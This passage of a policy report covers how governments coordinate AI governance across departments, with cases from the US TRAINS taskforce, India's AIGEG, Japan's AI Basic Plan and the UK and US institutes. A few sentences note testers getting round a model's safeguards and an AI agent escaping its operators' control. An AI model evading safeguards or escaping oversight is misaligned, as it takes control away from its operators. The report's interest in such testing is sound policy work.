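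If all six secondees arrive at the founding, their two-year terms will all end in the same month, and the secretariat will lose everyone who remembers why members agreed to the charter. Founders can prevent this by giving half the first group one-year terms and making at least one or two posts permanent. Each departing secondee should overlap with a successor for a few weeks and introduce them in person to the contacts in every member department.

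## Keeping departments with different mandates involved

A secretariat can have a contact in every member department and still get no replies. Officials answer to their own ministers for their own policy areas, and coordination helps some of them much more than others. To keep every department involved, a chair needs to know what each one hopes to gain from coordination.

### What departments want from coordination

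| Mandate | What the department wants | Where friction is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Predictable rules and few delays for companies | Regulators that want testing before release |
| Consumer protection | Facts about how products fail, and freedom to act on complaints | Companies' confidentiality, and ministries that promote AI |
| National security | Early access to the most capable models, and control over who learns what they can do | Departments that want to publish test results |
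| Health | Proof that a tool works on the country's own patients | General AI rules that overlook medical law |
| Labour | Forecasts of job losses early enough to plan retraining | Ministries that measure success by how fast firms adopt AI |
| Diplomacy | One national position before each international meeting | Departments that deal directly with their foreign counterparts |

Some of these aims conflict. Suppose a test finds that a popular chatbot gives hackers useful help. A security agency will want to keep the result quiet until the company fixes the fault, while a consumer regulator will want to warn the public. The economy ministry may worry about scaring off buyers, and the foreign ministry may already have promised to share such results with allies. All four are doing their jobs, so goodwill alone won't settle the disagreement, and the body needs a rule for resolving it.

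Other aims rarely come up. A labour ministry that sits through five discussions of testing methods for every one about jobs will probably start sending a deputy, and later stop sending anyone. This is harder to notice than a conflict, because departments in a conflict still attend.

The principles a government adopts can also favour one mandate over the others. One of the seven principles behind India's AI policy puts responsible innovation ahead of restraint when other things are equal, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's press office, PIB. This puts a consumer regulator at a disadvantage when it argues for restraint, although it can reply that other things are seldom equal.

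### Mapping duties and exposure

The secretariat can begin with a table that has one row for each department and answers four questions:

- Which laws does the department administer that could apply to an AI system?
- Where do the department and the organisations it oversees already use AI?
- Which AI failure would its minister have to explain to the legislature?
- What does it have that no other member has, such as a laboratory, inspectors or a register of complaints?

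The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a committee under the IT ministry, examined data protection, competition, employment, consumer and criminal law, among others, and concluded that existing laws could deal with many AI risks. The guidelines also called for an urgent review of the gaps. One example was the law that prohibits prenatal sex selection, which the committee wanted reviewed because an AI model that analyses radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. An official who enforces that law would notice this risk, which an engineer testing the model for accuracy would probably miss.

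A map also shows where duties overlap. PIB listed separate Indian bodies for cyber incidents, cybercrime, critical infrastructure, data protection and each main part of the financial sector. If hackers used a bank's AI assistant to steal customer data, at least four of those bodies could have a role. Before such an attack happens, they should agree which of them would lead.

The committee left copyright to a panel under the industry department and awaited its recommendations. Hindustan Times reported that the panel had fallen silent by October 2026. If the map assigns a subject to an outside body, it should therefore set a date for checking that the body is still working.

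### Core members and members on call

The map will probably show that only some departments have a stake in most of the agenda. Suppose a body of twelve departments meets four times a year and discusses six items each time. Six departments have a stake in at least half of the 24 items, and the other six in only three each. If a meeting takes each department two staff-days, including the reading, a labour ministry with three relevant items spends eight days a year as a full member. If the secretariat puts those three items on one agenda and invites the ministry only to that meeting, the ministry spends two. Doing this for all six departments with few relevant items would save 36 staff-days a year.

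The six busiest departments can therefore be core members, with the rest invited when a subject concerns them. The risk is that somebody will sometimes misjudge which items concern an absent department. To reduce this risk, the secretariat could send every agenda to all twelve departments three weeks ahead, any department could invite itself for an item, and the charter could name subjects that trigger an automatic invitation, such as hiring software for the labour ministry. Japan's institute involves 12 ministries and agencies, so it is less likely to overlook one, but it probably asks more of those with little at stake.

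Some departments will see being on call as a demotion. A simple, public criterion for core membership, such as a stake in a third of last year's agenda items, helps because it lets a department move into the core when its subject becomes more important.

### A task only that department can do

Each core member should have a task that no other member could take over. A health ministry can collect reports from hospitals, a consumer regulator can supply complaints data, and a foreign ministry can report what other governments are planning. Departments already do much of this work, so it adds little to their workload. If a department stops contributing, everyone can see what is missing, and the department can't assume that somebody else will fill in.

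In return, members need something they would miss, such as test results, time with a specialist or an early warning. Who receives these benefits affects whether departments contribute. The earlier checklist took its author 20 staff-days and saved every member 4, so a department was always better off not contributing. Suppose instead that only contributors can use the shared work. If k other departments contribute, a department that joins them saves a net 4(k + 1) − 20 staff-days, and one that stays out saves none. Joining breaks even with four other contributors and saves time with five or more.

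No department wants to contribute first, but none wants to be left out once most contribute, so this arrangement can settle with either no departments contributing or most of them. The core therefore needs at least six departments that commit at the same time, which a chair can arrange privately before the first meeting.

A coordination body should reserve only convenient benefits for departments that contribute, such as detailed results, specialists' time and a say in what to test next. If a test shows that a widely used system is dangerous, every department needs to know, including one that missed its deadline.

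### The US taskforce on testing AI for national security

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce had a narrow subject and members with very different abilities. The US government announced it on 20 November 2024, in a NIST fact sheet about the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. The US AI Safety Institute chaired it. MeriTalk listed the initial members:

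- the Department of Defense, through the National Security Agency and the CDAO, its lead office on AI;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members were to lend expertise, equipment and other resources, develop new ways to evaluate AI models, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a system do harm.

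The announcement did not assign subjects to members, but some matches are easy to guess. The institute would need people who already know the answer to judge whether a model's response about a nuclear weapon is correct, and therefore dangerous. The Energy Department's laboratories employ such people, and the laboratories would learn what the newest models can do in their field.

The group initially included no departments concerned with consumers, labour or diplomacy. Even the State Department, which co-hosted the international meeting where the group was announced, was not an initial member. This kept the group focused, though *US Government Team Formed to Serve as AI Watchdog* (Smith, 2024) reported that it was expected to grow as its work went on.

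It is unclear whether the taskforce has stayed active. The launch documents describe only plans. NIST's fact sheet still included the taskforce when it was updated on 4 February 2025, about two weeks after the change of president, so the new administration had not visibly dropped it by then. But the update does not show that the taskforce was still meeting. Since then, the institute that chaired it has been restructured, has changed its name twice and has lost two directors. On the other hand, the taskforce's subject suited the shift in government priorities towards security. GAO's 2025 list of ten federal AI groups omits the taskforce, but this means little because the list also omits the Chief AI Officers Council.

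Much of the taskforce's work would be classified, so the public might not be able to tell whether it was still active. A congressional committee with cleared staff could find out by asking when the last joint test took place and which agencies took part.

### India's AI Governance and Economic Group

India's group has a wide subject and a narrower membership. The IT ministry, known as MeitY, created it with a two-page memorandum dated 13 April 2026, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). Three of its ten members come from that ministry. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is the chair, the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, is vice-chair, and the ministry's top official is the convener. The other seven, whom NDTV Profit's *Govt Sets Up High-Level AI Governance Group to Steer Policy, Jobs Impact* also lists, are:

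- the government's principal scientific adviser;
- its chief economic adviser;
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank;
- the top officials for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology;
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

The memorandum gives them nine tasks:

1. Coordinate policy across ministries, departments and regulators.
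2. Review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that companies comply with local laws.
3. Oversee national AI governance initiatives in the public and private sectors.
4. Promote responsible innovation and useful deployment in key sectors.
5. Study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need to amend laws.
6. Develop India's position and strategy on AI governance.
7. Work with industry on a ten-year plan for deploying AI, including which jobs it will affect and where.
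8. Sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".
9. Assess effects on the labour market in advance and plan for the transition.

IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* called this mandate "rather broad". It also extends well beyond the departments represented. The last three tasks all deal with jobs, but the labour ministry has no seat. The external affairs ministry has none either, although the sixth task concerns India's position. In July 2026 the government chose a minister of state from that ministry to lead its delegation to the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, according to ANI's *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

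Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that officials also expected the group to steer most AI funding towards a few uses in health care, agriculture and education, with measurable results in 12 to 18 months. The ministries for those sectors have no seats either. Nothing in the memorandum prevents the group from inviting them, and the chief economic adviser can analyse jobs without a labour official present. But no text gives those ministries a right to see the group's papers.

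India's central bank, the RBI, would be a useful addition. According to Creative First, the seven principles in the national guidelines were adapted from the RBI's August 2025 report on AI in finance. That report also includes a sample form for reporting AI incidents. The guidelines call for a national database of such incidents, so the RBI has already designed part of what the group would need. The top economic affairs official may be able to speak for financial policy, but cannot supply the RBI's incident reports.

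#### The chair and the expert committee

The Indian law firm JSA (2025) described the original proposal as a permanent body chaired by the principal scientific adviser, who has no industry to promote. A minister carries more weight with other ministers, but Vaishnaw also runs railways and broadcasting, according to Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*. The change of chair turned a centrally chaired group into one with a lead department.

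The IT ministry's top official also chairs the group's six-member expert committee. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists the other members as two academics, B. Ravindran of IIT Madras and Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar, and representatives of three industry bodies, Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology. The committee supplies expertise, briefs the group on matters of national importance, reports on new AI capabilities, identifies risks and gaps, follows developments abroad and advises on diplomacy. Half its members represent industry, and none represents consumers, workers or patients. The ministries responsible for these groups are also missing from the main group.

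#### What the group has done since April

The memorandum sets no meeting frequency, quorum or decision rule, and the group does not appear to have published minutes or meeting dates. The fullest account of its work is Business Standard's *Rethink on safe harbour rules for AI models and tools* (July 2026), which quotes unnamed officials. They said the group and its expert committee were discussing an AI law, including whether developers of the most advanced models should keep the legal immunity that online platforms have for their users' content. According to the officials, both bodies had suggested starting with high-impact sectors such as finance and public services, and wanted the government to speed up its AI Safety Institute, partly to help India gain access to foreign models.

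So the members were probably talking to one another three months after the founding, but it is less clear whether they did so in the group's meetings or through the ministry. In early July the group's convener, S Krishnan, described the possible law as his ministry's work and said its officials could prepare a draft, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

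In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI rules within 30 days (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). By 6 December it was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, 2026, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*). The delay is weak evidence about the group because it is only a month and the paper belongs to the ministry. In November a commentary in Mint (2026) counted the creation of both bodies as progress on the guidelines. A better test next year would be whether the group's decisions have led any ministry outside the IT portfolio to change a rule.

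### How members decide, and how each method fails

The model charter earlier in this report sets a quorum but does not specify how members make decisions. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects. This protects every department's legal duties, and members usually carry out decisions they have accepted, but it also gives each member a veto. If each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, a body of six passes 74 per cent of proposals (0.95⁶) and a body of twelve passes 54 per cent (0.95¹²). In practice, objections are not independent, since one department's complaint often prompts another's or makes it unnecessary. Drafters also avoid vetoes by making the text vaguer, so a body may approve every proposal without changing much.

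Letting the chair decide is faster, but the result depends on who the chair is. If the economy minister chairs the committee, a consumer regulator that loses twice may stop bringing disputes and start acting alone. A chair also usually can't order an independent regulator to use a power that the regulator holds by statute. Indian officials have described their group as advisory, and IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* leaves regulators with their own roles, so the chair's decision would be advice that a regulator could decline.

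Sending disputes to ministers works when officials do it sparingly, but they may do it too often if each side expects to win. Suppose an economy ministry and a regulator disagree about how many days a company must test an AI product before releasing it. The ministry expects the deciding minister to choose 10 days, and the regulator expects 50. To avoid escalation, each would accept a result 10 days worse than it expects. The ministry will then accept at most 20 days and the regulator at least 40, so they can't settle. If both knew from past disputes that the minister tends to choose about 30, the ministry would accept up to 40 and the regulator as few as 20, so they could agree on any number in between. A short record of each ruling and its reasons, open to all members, would therefore reduce the number of disputes that reach ministers.

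Escalation can also fail because officials don't use it. They may think that sending a dispute upwards makes them look incompetent, so they declare a partial agreement and leave out the hard part. Automatic escalation after two meetings helps only if someone reports that the item is still open, and the secretariat is better placed to do so than either side.

A body doesn't need the same method for every decision. The charter could add this clause:

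> Members decide by consensus. If a department objects, it gives its reason in writing within ten working days, and the chair then decides. If the decision would use another department's money, staff or legal powers without its consent, the chair sends it to the minister named in the annex instead.

The chair can settle ordinary matters such as testing methods or the format of a report, while departments keep control of their own powers. When members disagree about whether a decision uses a department's powers, that department's lawyers should have the first say, because other members can still take the question to the minister.

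### Sharing information across secrecy levels and data laws

Secrecy rules may prevent members from sharing information they want to share. Officials can normally read a secret document only if they have the right security clearance and need the document for their work. If only five of twelve member departments have cleared representatives, a secret test result can reach at most five departments, and health and labour are unlikely to be among them.

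Data protection laws commonly restrict the use of personal data to the purpose for which an organisation collected it, so a hospital may be unable to pass patient records to a committee that studies AI failures. Companies also restrict sharing when they let a government test an unreleased model on condition that the results stay within one agency.

An agreement between members can settle who may see a document, on which computer systems, for how long, and whether they may pass it on. It can't give anyone a clearance or override a statute. Before drafting the agreement, lawyers should separate the rules that departments made for themselves, which they can waive, from those that only the legislature can change. A department can also ask a company to relax its conditions on sharing, but this is much easier while negotiating access to the model than after signing.

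Often the other members don't need the protected part. If an AI tool misreads scans at a hospital, they need to know the product's name and version, what went wrong, roughly how many cases there were and what the hospital did about it. None of this requires patient records. Small numbers can still identify people, especially if only one hospital uses the product, so the form should offer ranges such as "fewer than ten".

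When test results are secret, the testing agency can write a shorter version alongside the full report that gives the action to take but not how testers found the problem. A transport ministry could then learn that it should keep a certain model off its control systems until the company issues a fix. Intelligence agencies have long done this by putting the releasable text below a "tear line". The agency should write both versions at once because a later request to declassify the report has to compete with newer work. The transport ministry still has to take the advice on trust, and it may ignore an expensive instruction that nobody can explain. It would help if each core department had at least one official cleared to read the full report.

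Departments that share test scores should also share how they ran the tests. In 2024 technical experts from the US, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a joint exercise that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its abilities in several languages. NIST reported that small differences in method could affect the results. Two departments can therefore test the same model competently and get different scores. If they share only the scores, they may argue about who made a mistake. A sharing agreement should cover the model version, the settings and, where secrecy allows, the questions.

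No agreement can fully remove a department's fear of reporting a failure to a regulator, because the regulator may have a legal duty to act on a breach it learns of and can't waive that duty. The secretariat can collect reports and remove the department's name before circulating them. In a body of twelve members, this hides the department's identity only if the failure could have happened in several departments. A report about the border control system, for example, would identify the department that runs it.

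### Does a wide membership dilute responsibility?

The main objection to involving many departments is that nobody is responsible for the result. The volunteer's dilemma, a model from game theory, shows how nobody may take on the work even when everyone wants it done. Suppose warning a supplier about a fault takes one department a day and saves every department two days. Each would rather give the warning than have nobody do it, but would prefer that another department did.

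If n departments each decide whether to send the warning without consulting each other, and c and b are the cost and benefit, then in the symmetric equilibrium each sends it with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). The probability that nobody does is (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)). When the cost is half the benefit, one department on its own would always send the warning. With two departments, each sends it half the time, and no warning goes out 25 per cent of the time. With twelve, each sends it only 6 per cent of the time, and no warning goes out 47 per cent of the time.

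Unlike in the model, officials can talk to each other. Naming one department and a deadline for each task, and listing the others as contributors, removes the uncertainty that causes the problem. But departments then have a reason to avoid being named, because the named one takes the blame, and members may prefer to write "all departments" in the minutes. A chair can refuse to record an action unless one department is responsible for it.

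A smaller committee would not necessarily concentrate responsibility, because the laws that apply to an AI system stay with the departments that administer them, whether or not those departments have a seat. If the committee leaves out the health ministry, nobody else gains the power to approve medical software, and the committee learns about the ministry's objections later.

Overlap can also be useful. If one regulator catches 70 per cent of dangerous products, two that work independently and equally well would catch 91 per cent, because both would miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). But each might relax because the other is checking. If both fell to 40 per cent, together they would catch 64 per cent, which is worse than one careful regulator. The second regulator helps as long as both stay above about 45 per cent, which means losing no more than about a third of their effectiveness. Nobody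 seems to have measured this for AI. A coordination body could check by giving both regulators the same few products and comparing what they find.

The objection is strongest in an emergency. If a government has hours to decide whether to order a system offline, one minister with full authority is much better placed to act than twelve departments with partial powers. The map of legal duties should therefore show who can give that order for each type of system, and members should know that person's name and phone number.

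## Planning the yearly work

Emergency contact lists go out of date quickly. If each of twelve departments' entries has a 90 per cent chance of still being right after a year, the chance that all twelve are right is only 28 per cent (0.9¹²). Recurring duties, such as a report to the legislature, a plan that ministers must revise or a joint exercise, give people a reason to check the list and most of what else a coordination body produces. These duties fall due on a set date, even when interest in AI is low.

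### Why fixed duties bring members back

When a coordination body has no fixed duties, officials decide before each meeting whether the agenda is worth their time, and once attention has faded they often decide it isn't. Fixed duties give departments a stronger reason to take part. If the body is revising a national plan, a department that stays away lets others write the paragraph on its subject, and its minister will have to accept the result. If the body has to report to the legislature, readers outside the government may ask where the report is. An exercise requires people to reserve a day months ahead, and everyone notices if a department sends nobody.

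Fixed duties also affect what officials expect of one another. An official has more reason to contribute if the arrangement seems likely to last, and it seems more likely to last when the law sets a deadline for next December.

Officials can still miss a statutory deadline, as they may have done with the US plan for AI research. But an outsider could spot that possible delay only because the statute set a date.

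Some duties lead to decisions that change a department's rules, its spending or who is responsible for a task, while others produce only documents. A yearly report can take hundreds of hours without leading to any such decision if each department sends a paragraph about its own activities and the secretariat combines them. A chair can test a report by asking what any department did differently because of it.

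A progress report that finds work on schedule may reveal little about whether the work will achieve anything. In June 2020, Japanese officials reviewed the first year of the country's AI strategy across seven areas, including education, data infrastructure and ethics. They found the work broadly on schedule, according to the Cabinet Office's draft review, *「ＡＩ戦略２０１９」フォローアップ（案）* (2020). In early 2026, a participant in a government working group complained that people had been debating data for years and nothing had changed, and the group's interim summary conceded that earlier data strategies had not really succeeded. The 2020 review may still have been accurate, since it covered only one year.

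### Japan's AI Basic Plan

Japan's AI Promotion Act requires the government to keep a national plan for AI. The cabinet adopted the first version, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, to aim for a fuller version by the summer, according to the Cabinet Office's April discussion paper on the revision, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). Five working groups met 18 times between 2 February and 30 March to discuss subjects including investment, regulation, skills, data and the AI Safety Institute.

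Japan's government had a draft of its revised AI plan by 19 June (Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, 2026). The revised plan followed on 14 July, less than seven months after the first plan (Cabinet Office, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, 2026).

Both versions commit the government to revising the plan every year. The English translation has "in principle annually", while the Japanese wording, which the Cabinet Office kept in the revised text, is closer to "every year for the time being". Because the commitment is part of the plan, a later government could probably drop it by leaving a sentence out of the next version.

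The fast schedule left little time for public comment or for learning from the first plan. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business group, objected in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft, and asked for about a month. It said it had made the same complaint about an earlier consultation on AI guidelines. The working groups started only 41 days after the cabinet adopted the first plan, when few measures could have had results.

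Officials still made changes between the draft and the July text. They added a measure, involving eight ministries and agencies, on the unauthorised use of people's voices. It is unclear whether public comments prompted this.

#### Who has to report what

The revised plan makes the Strategy Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and all other ministers, responsible for follow-up. Its members are to set benchmarks and track how far departments have carried out the plan. A council of senior officials supports them, and an expert panel gives advice. The council's terms of reference, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025), list 39 member posts and name the minister for AI strategy as chair. Listing posts instead of people is sensible, but the terms leave meeting frequency and similar matters to the chair.

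Departments have no set date or form for reporting to the Headquarters. Its ministers can ask departments for any cooperation they need, according to a summary of the Act in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). The April discussion paper had a diagram in which the Headquarters asks ministries to check their rules and the ministries report improvements. The July version describes a mechanism to "encourage ministries and agencies to voluntarily inspect and review" their rules. How much the ministers learn will therefore depend on how persistently the Cabinet Office's staff ask.

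The plan's governance section contains 17 measures. Each has a lead ministry or a single owner, but none has a completion date. For eight of them, the list of those responsible ends with "relevant ministries and agencies", so a department that doesn't want to take part can decide it isn't relevant.

Two promises from December 2025 show why numbers and dates matter. Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 government staff have access to Gennai, the government's own AI system, from May 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026). The July text puts the figure at 180,000, so the government appears to have met the target, though the text doesn't separate people who have access from those who use Gennai regularly. The other promise was to double the AI Safety Institute's staff. The July text calls for more staff at the institute but gives no number, so a reader can't tell whether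 the government has met the target, missed it or dropped it.

#### The plan and the budget

The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary of AI spending for fiscal year 2026, groups ministries' programmes under the plan's headings, which gives ministries a reason to want their programmes in the plan. The July date also helps, since Japanese ministries normally submit their budget requests at the end of August.

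The total rose from 196.9 billion yen to 502.7 billion, but one new economy ministry programme, to develop AI models for robots, accounts for 77 per cent of the new total. All but about 3 billion yen goes to using and developing AI. The rest presumably covers the plan's other two headings, governance and social change. There is therefore much less money to attract a department concerned mainly with safety than one that promotes industry.

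#### How often the Japanese bodies meet

The Headquarters first met on 12 September 2025, for 20 minutes. Ministers approved the items as drafted and several made statements, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (2025). The third meeting was in December. The fourth was not until June, when the Headquarters considered the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（素案）*, the Japanese draft of the revision. That gap would count as a lapse under the 120-day rule in the model charter. But officials and experts were meeting throughout the spring, so the ministers seem to have left the work to them and returned when there was a text to approve.

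The council's working-level group met for an hour on 22 January 2026, with 45 participants listed in the minutes (Cabinet Office, *第 2 回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨*, 2026). The agenda allotted 20 minutes to presentations on the plan to strengthen the AI Safety Institute and 5 minutes to questions. The published minutes cover only this item, and they record that departments asked questions but mention no decision. The group may have decided something under the other items, but 45 people would struggle to settle a disagreement in five minutes.

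The group met again on 7 April, with 42 named participants, according to the Cabinet Office's *第３回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026). About 24 of the January participants returned. The defence ministry sent a team leader instead of a division director, while the consumer agency sent a more senior official than before. Two meetings in 11 weeks, with steady attendance and no general fall in rank, are signs of an active group.

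The council's predecessor looked weaker. Its second meeting, in May 2025, lasted half an hour, and at least five members sent substitutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第 2 回） 議事要旨* (2025). The new council may be doing better because it has a plan to revise, or because the prime minister is pushing for results. Telling the two explanations apart would require a year in which she is busy with something else.

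### A model year

A coordination body with twelve member departments could use the following calendar. "Principals" are the ministers or top officials who run those departments. The working group of directors or their deputies meets every month.

| Month | Fixed event | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principals' meeting | About ten actions for the year, each with an owner and a date |
| 4 | Principals' meeting | Rulings on disputes that officials could not settle |
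| 5 | Joint exercise on an AI incident | A list of faults and of how long each step took |
| 7 | Principals' meeting | Owners and money for repairing the faults |
| 9 | Shared publication | Guidance that at least two departments agree to apply |
| 10 | Principals' meeting | Revised plan, and next year's dates |
| 12 | Report to the legislature | Every action from month 1, including the unfinished ones |

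The exercise comes before the July meeting so that departments can include the repairs in their next budget requests. If a country's budget year starts at a different time, the whole calendar should shift to match.

The principals' meetings can be short if officials have done the preparation. Japan's ministers needed 20 minutes, with a finished text in front of them. If nothing is ready for a decision, the meeting should still be held on its planned date, because cancelling one makes it easier to cancel the next, but it could be a 15-minute video call.

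#### What it costs

This example covers the time that member departments spend and leaves out the secretariat. The hours include preparation.

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Principals' meetings | 4 meetings × 12 members × 8 hours | 384 |
| Working meetings | 12 meetings × 12 members × 4 hours | 576 |
| **All meetings** | | **960** |
| Joint exercise | 12 members × 2 officials × 8 hours | 192 |
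| Shared publication | 3 departments × 40 hours | 120 |
| Updating the action list | 12 members × 12 months × 30 minutes | 72 |
| **Everything** | | **1,344** |

The meetings take 80 hours per member each year, or ten working days. Other work raises the average to 112 hours, or 14 days. Together, the twelve departments spend 168 days, less than one official's working year.

That is a small commitment for a government, but each department still has to judge whether it gets 14 days' worth of benefit. The checklist in the earlier example saved each member 4 days, so a department would need almost four results as useful as that to recover its time. One shared publication a year won't be enough. The rest of the benefit has to come from early warnings, test results and disputes settled without lawyers, which are much harder to count.

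The monthly working meetings take the most time and are the easiest to cut. If six core members attend all twelve and the other six attend three each, the total falls from 576 hours to 360. The 216 hours saved would be more than enough for the joint exercise.

### Running a joint exercise

Cooperation on exercises still seems fairly uncommon, judging by the World Internet Conference's assessment, though its indicator could miss domestic exercises.

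An exercise could test the division of responsibilities in Japan's revised plan. The National Police Agency leads on responding to cyberattacks, fraud and terrorism that make use of AI. The Cabinet Secretariat leads a group of 12 bodies on defending government systems and critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office leads on strengthening the AI Safety Institute, which includes sharing information in a crisis. An AI-enabled attack on a bank could involve all three, as well as the financial regulator. The division is reasonable, but unless officials practise, they may spend the first hour of an attack working out which department to contact.

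An exercise could run as follows:

1. Two organisers write a scenario and keep it to themselves. For example, an AI assistant that hospitals and the tax office both use has started sending personal data to strangers.
2. At nine o'clock they tell one department only.
3. They record how long it takes until every affected department has the same facts, until someone with the legal power decides whether to switch the assistant off, and until departments agree on a public statement.
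4. Halfway through, they announce that the main contact in one department is unreachable.
5. That afternoon, participants turn each fault into an action with an owner and a date.

The organisers should not try to make the exercise go well. If everyone receives the scenario a week ahead, departments will prepare polished answers and the body will learn very little. Officials also need to know that nobody will use their mistakes against them, so the report to the legislature could describe the mistakes without naming who made them.

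Repeating the exercise each year allows some comparison. If everyone had the same facts after 95 minutes in the first year and after 40 minutes in the second, the body has probably improved. An easier scenario or returning participants could also explain the difference, so the organisers should keep the difficulty similar and change some of the people.

### A public list of actions

The list should be short enough for a minister to read in a few minutes. These entries are invented.

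| Action | Owner | First date | Current date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a common form for reporting AI failures | Health ministry | 31 March | 31 March | Done |
| Call every number on the emergency contact list | Secretariat | 30 April | 30 June | Late, two posts vacant |
| Agree which regulator leads when a bank's AI tool leaks data | Finance ministry | 30 September | 30 September | Open |

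Each action needs wording that lets an outsider tell whether it is finished. "Strengthen cooperation on AI incidents" has no clear end point, so it could stay on the list indefinitely. The original due date should remain visible after someone changes it; otherwise, an action that is two years late could look as if it is due next month. Members should mark abandoned actions as abandoned and give the reason, rather than delete the row.

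A published date helps outsiders even when the body misses it, as India's copyright committee showed. The evidence that publishing dates makes departments work faster is weaker. GAO publishes the status of its recommendations on federal AI requirements, yet agencies were slow to carry them out. GAO is an outside auditor, though, and members of a coordination body may feel more obliged to finish actions they chose themselves.

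A coordination body that chooses its own actions is tempted to pick easy ones. If each of ten actions independently has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, all ten will do so in only about one year in nine (0.8¹⁰ is roughly 11 per cent). A body that reports a perfect record every year has probably set itself very little to do. The chair could ask for at least three actions that require a department to change one of its own rules, and accept that some of these will be late.

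Some actions, such as repairing a weakness in a border control system, are too sensitive to publish in full. The public list can still give their owners and due dates, while cleared officials keep the details. If details are withheld for more than a few actions, a legislative committee with the right clearances should see the full list once a year.

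## Getting through changes of government, new rival bodies and crises

A yearly calendar is based on the assumption that a coordination body will keep roughly the same minister, subject and members all year. An election, a new task force or a serious incident can change all three within weeks. A secretariat can prepare for these events by deciding beforehand which work to protect and which to give up.

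### The British and American institutes since 2025

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 under a Conservative government. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, about seven months after taking office. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) welcomed the new name for drawing attention to protection against "the risks AI poses to national security and crime".

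The Commerce Department announced the American institute in November 2023. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That November it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which its testers got round the model's safeguards with publicly available methods. It published an evaluation of an OpenAI model in December.

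On his third day back in office, President Trump ordered a review of all agency actions taken under his predecessor's AI order. Brookings urged him to keep the institute. He did, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This followed Trump's September order on using the term "super intelligence" for AI, Executive Order 14434, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

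The centre's main work continued under each name, but much else changed.

| | Late 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Publishing results | Two evaluations in two months | Stopped |
| Reporting line | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, and informally the White House |
| Legal basis | No statute | A House committee advanced a bill in June |

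Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the Commerce Department manages the current reviews. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. That was more than a year after the centre was renamed in 2025, so the new name is unlikely to be the direct cause. The changes of director were closer in time. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Fall resigned in July, three months after replacing the director who left in April.

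The Associated Press put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The Japan AI Safety Institute estimates that the American centre has about 60 staff and the British institute about 200. That is roughly $170,000 per person in the United States and $400,000 in Britain, which has to cover computing as well as pay. An institute with that much more money can take on a new priority without dropping existing work, as a poorer one would have to.

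#### Adaptation or loss of purpose

Brookings made the best case for accepting a new label when it argued that "safety institute" was a misnomer, because safety is only one of several qualities that NIST's risk framework expects of trustworthy AI. But security is also only one item on that list, which includes privacy, transparency and the management of harmful bias, so replacing "safety" with "security" doesn't make the name more complete. A member department that deals with discrimination in hiring has reason to wonder whether the institute still serves its needs.

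Brookings also dismissed fears of out-of-control AI systems with superhuman powers as science fantasy that distracted policymakers. Nineteen months later, "model control and accountability" was one of three subjects on which a White House task force commissioned a risk report. This is a broader concern, since an AI agent can escape its operators' control without being superhuman. Still, a subject that looked like a liability just after a change of government was back on the official agenda before the next presidential election. A body that has to drop a subject could keep an archive of past work and one specialist to follow the subject, which costs much less than starting again.

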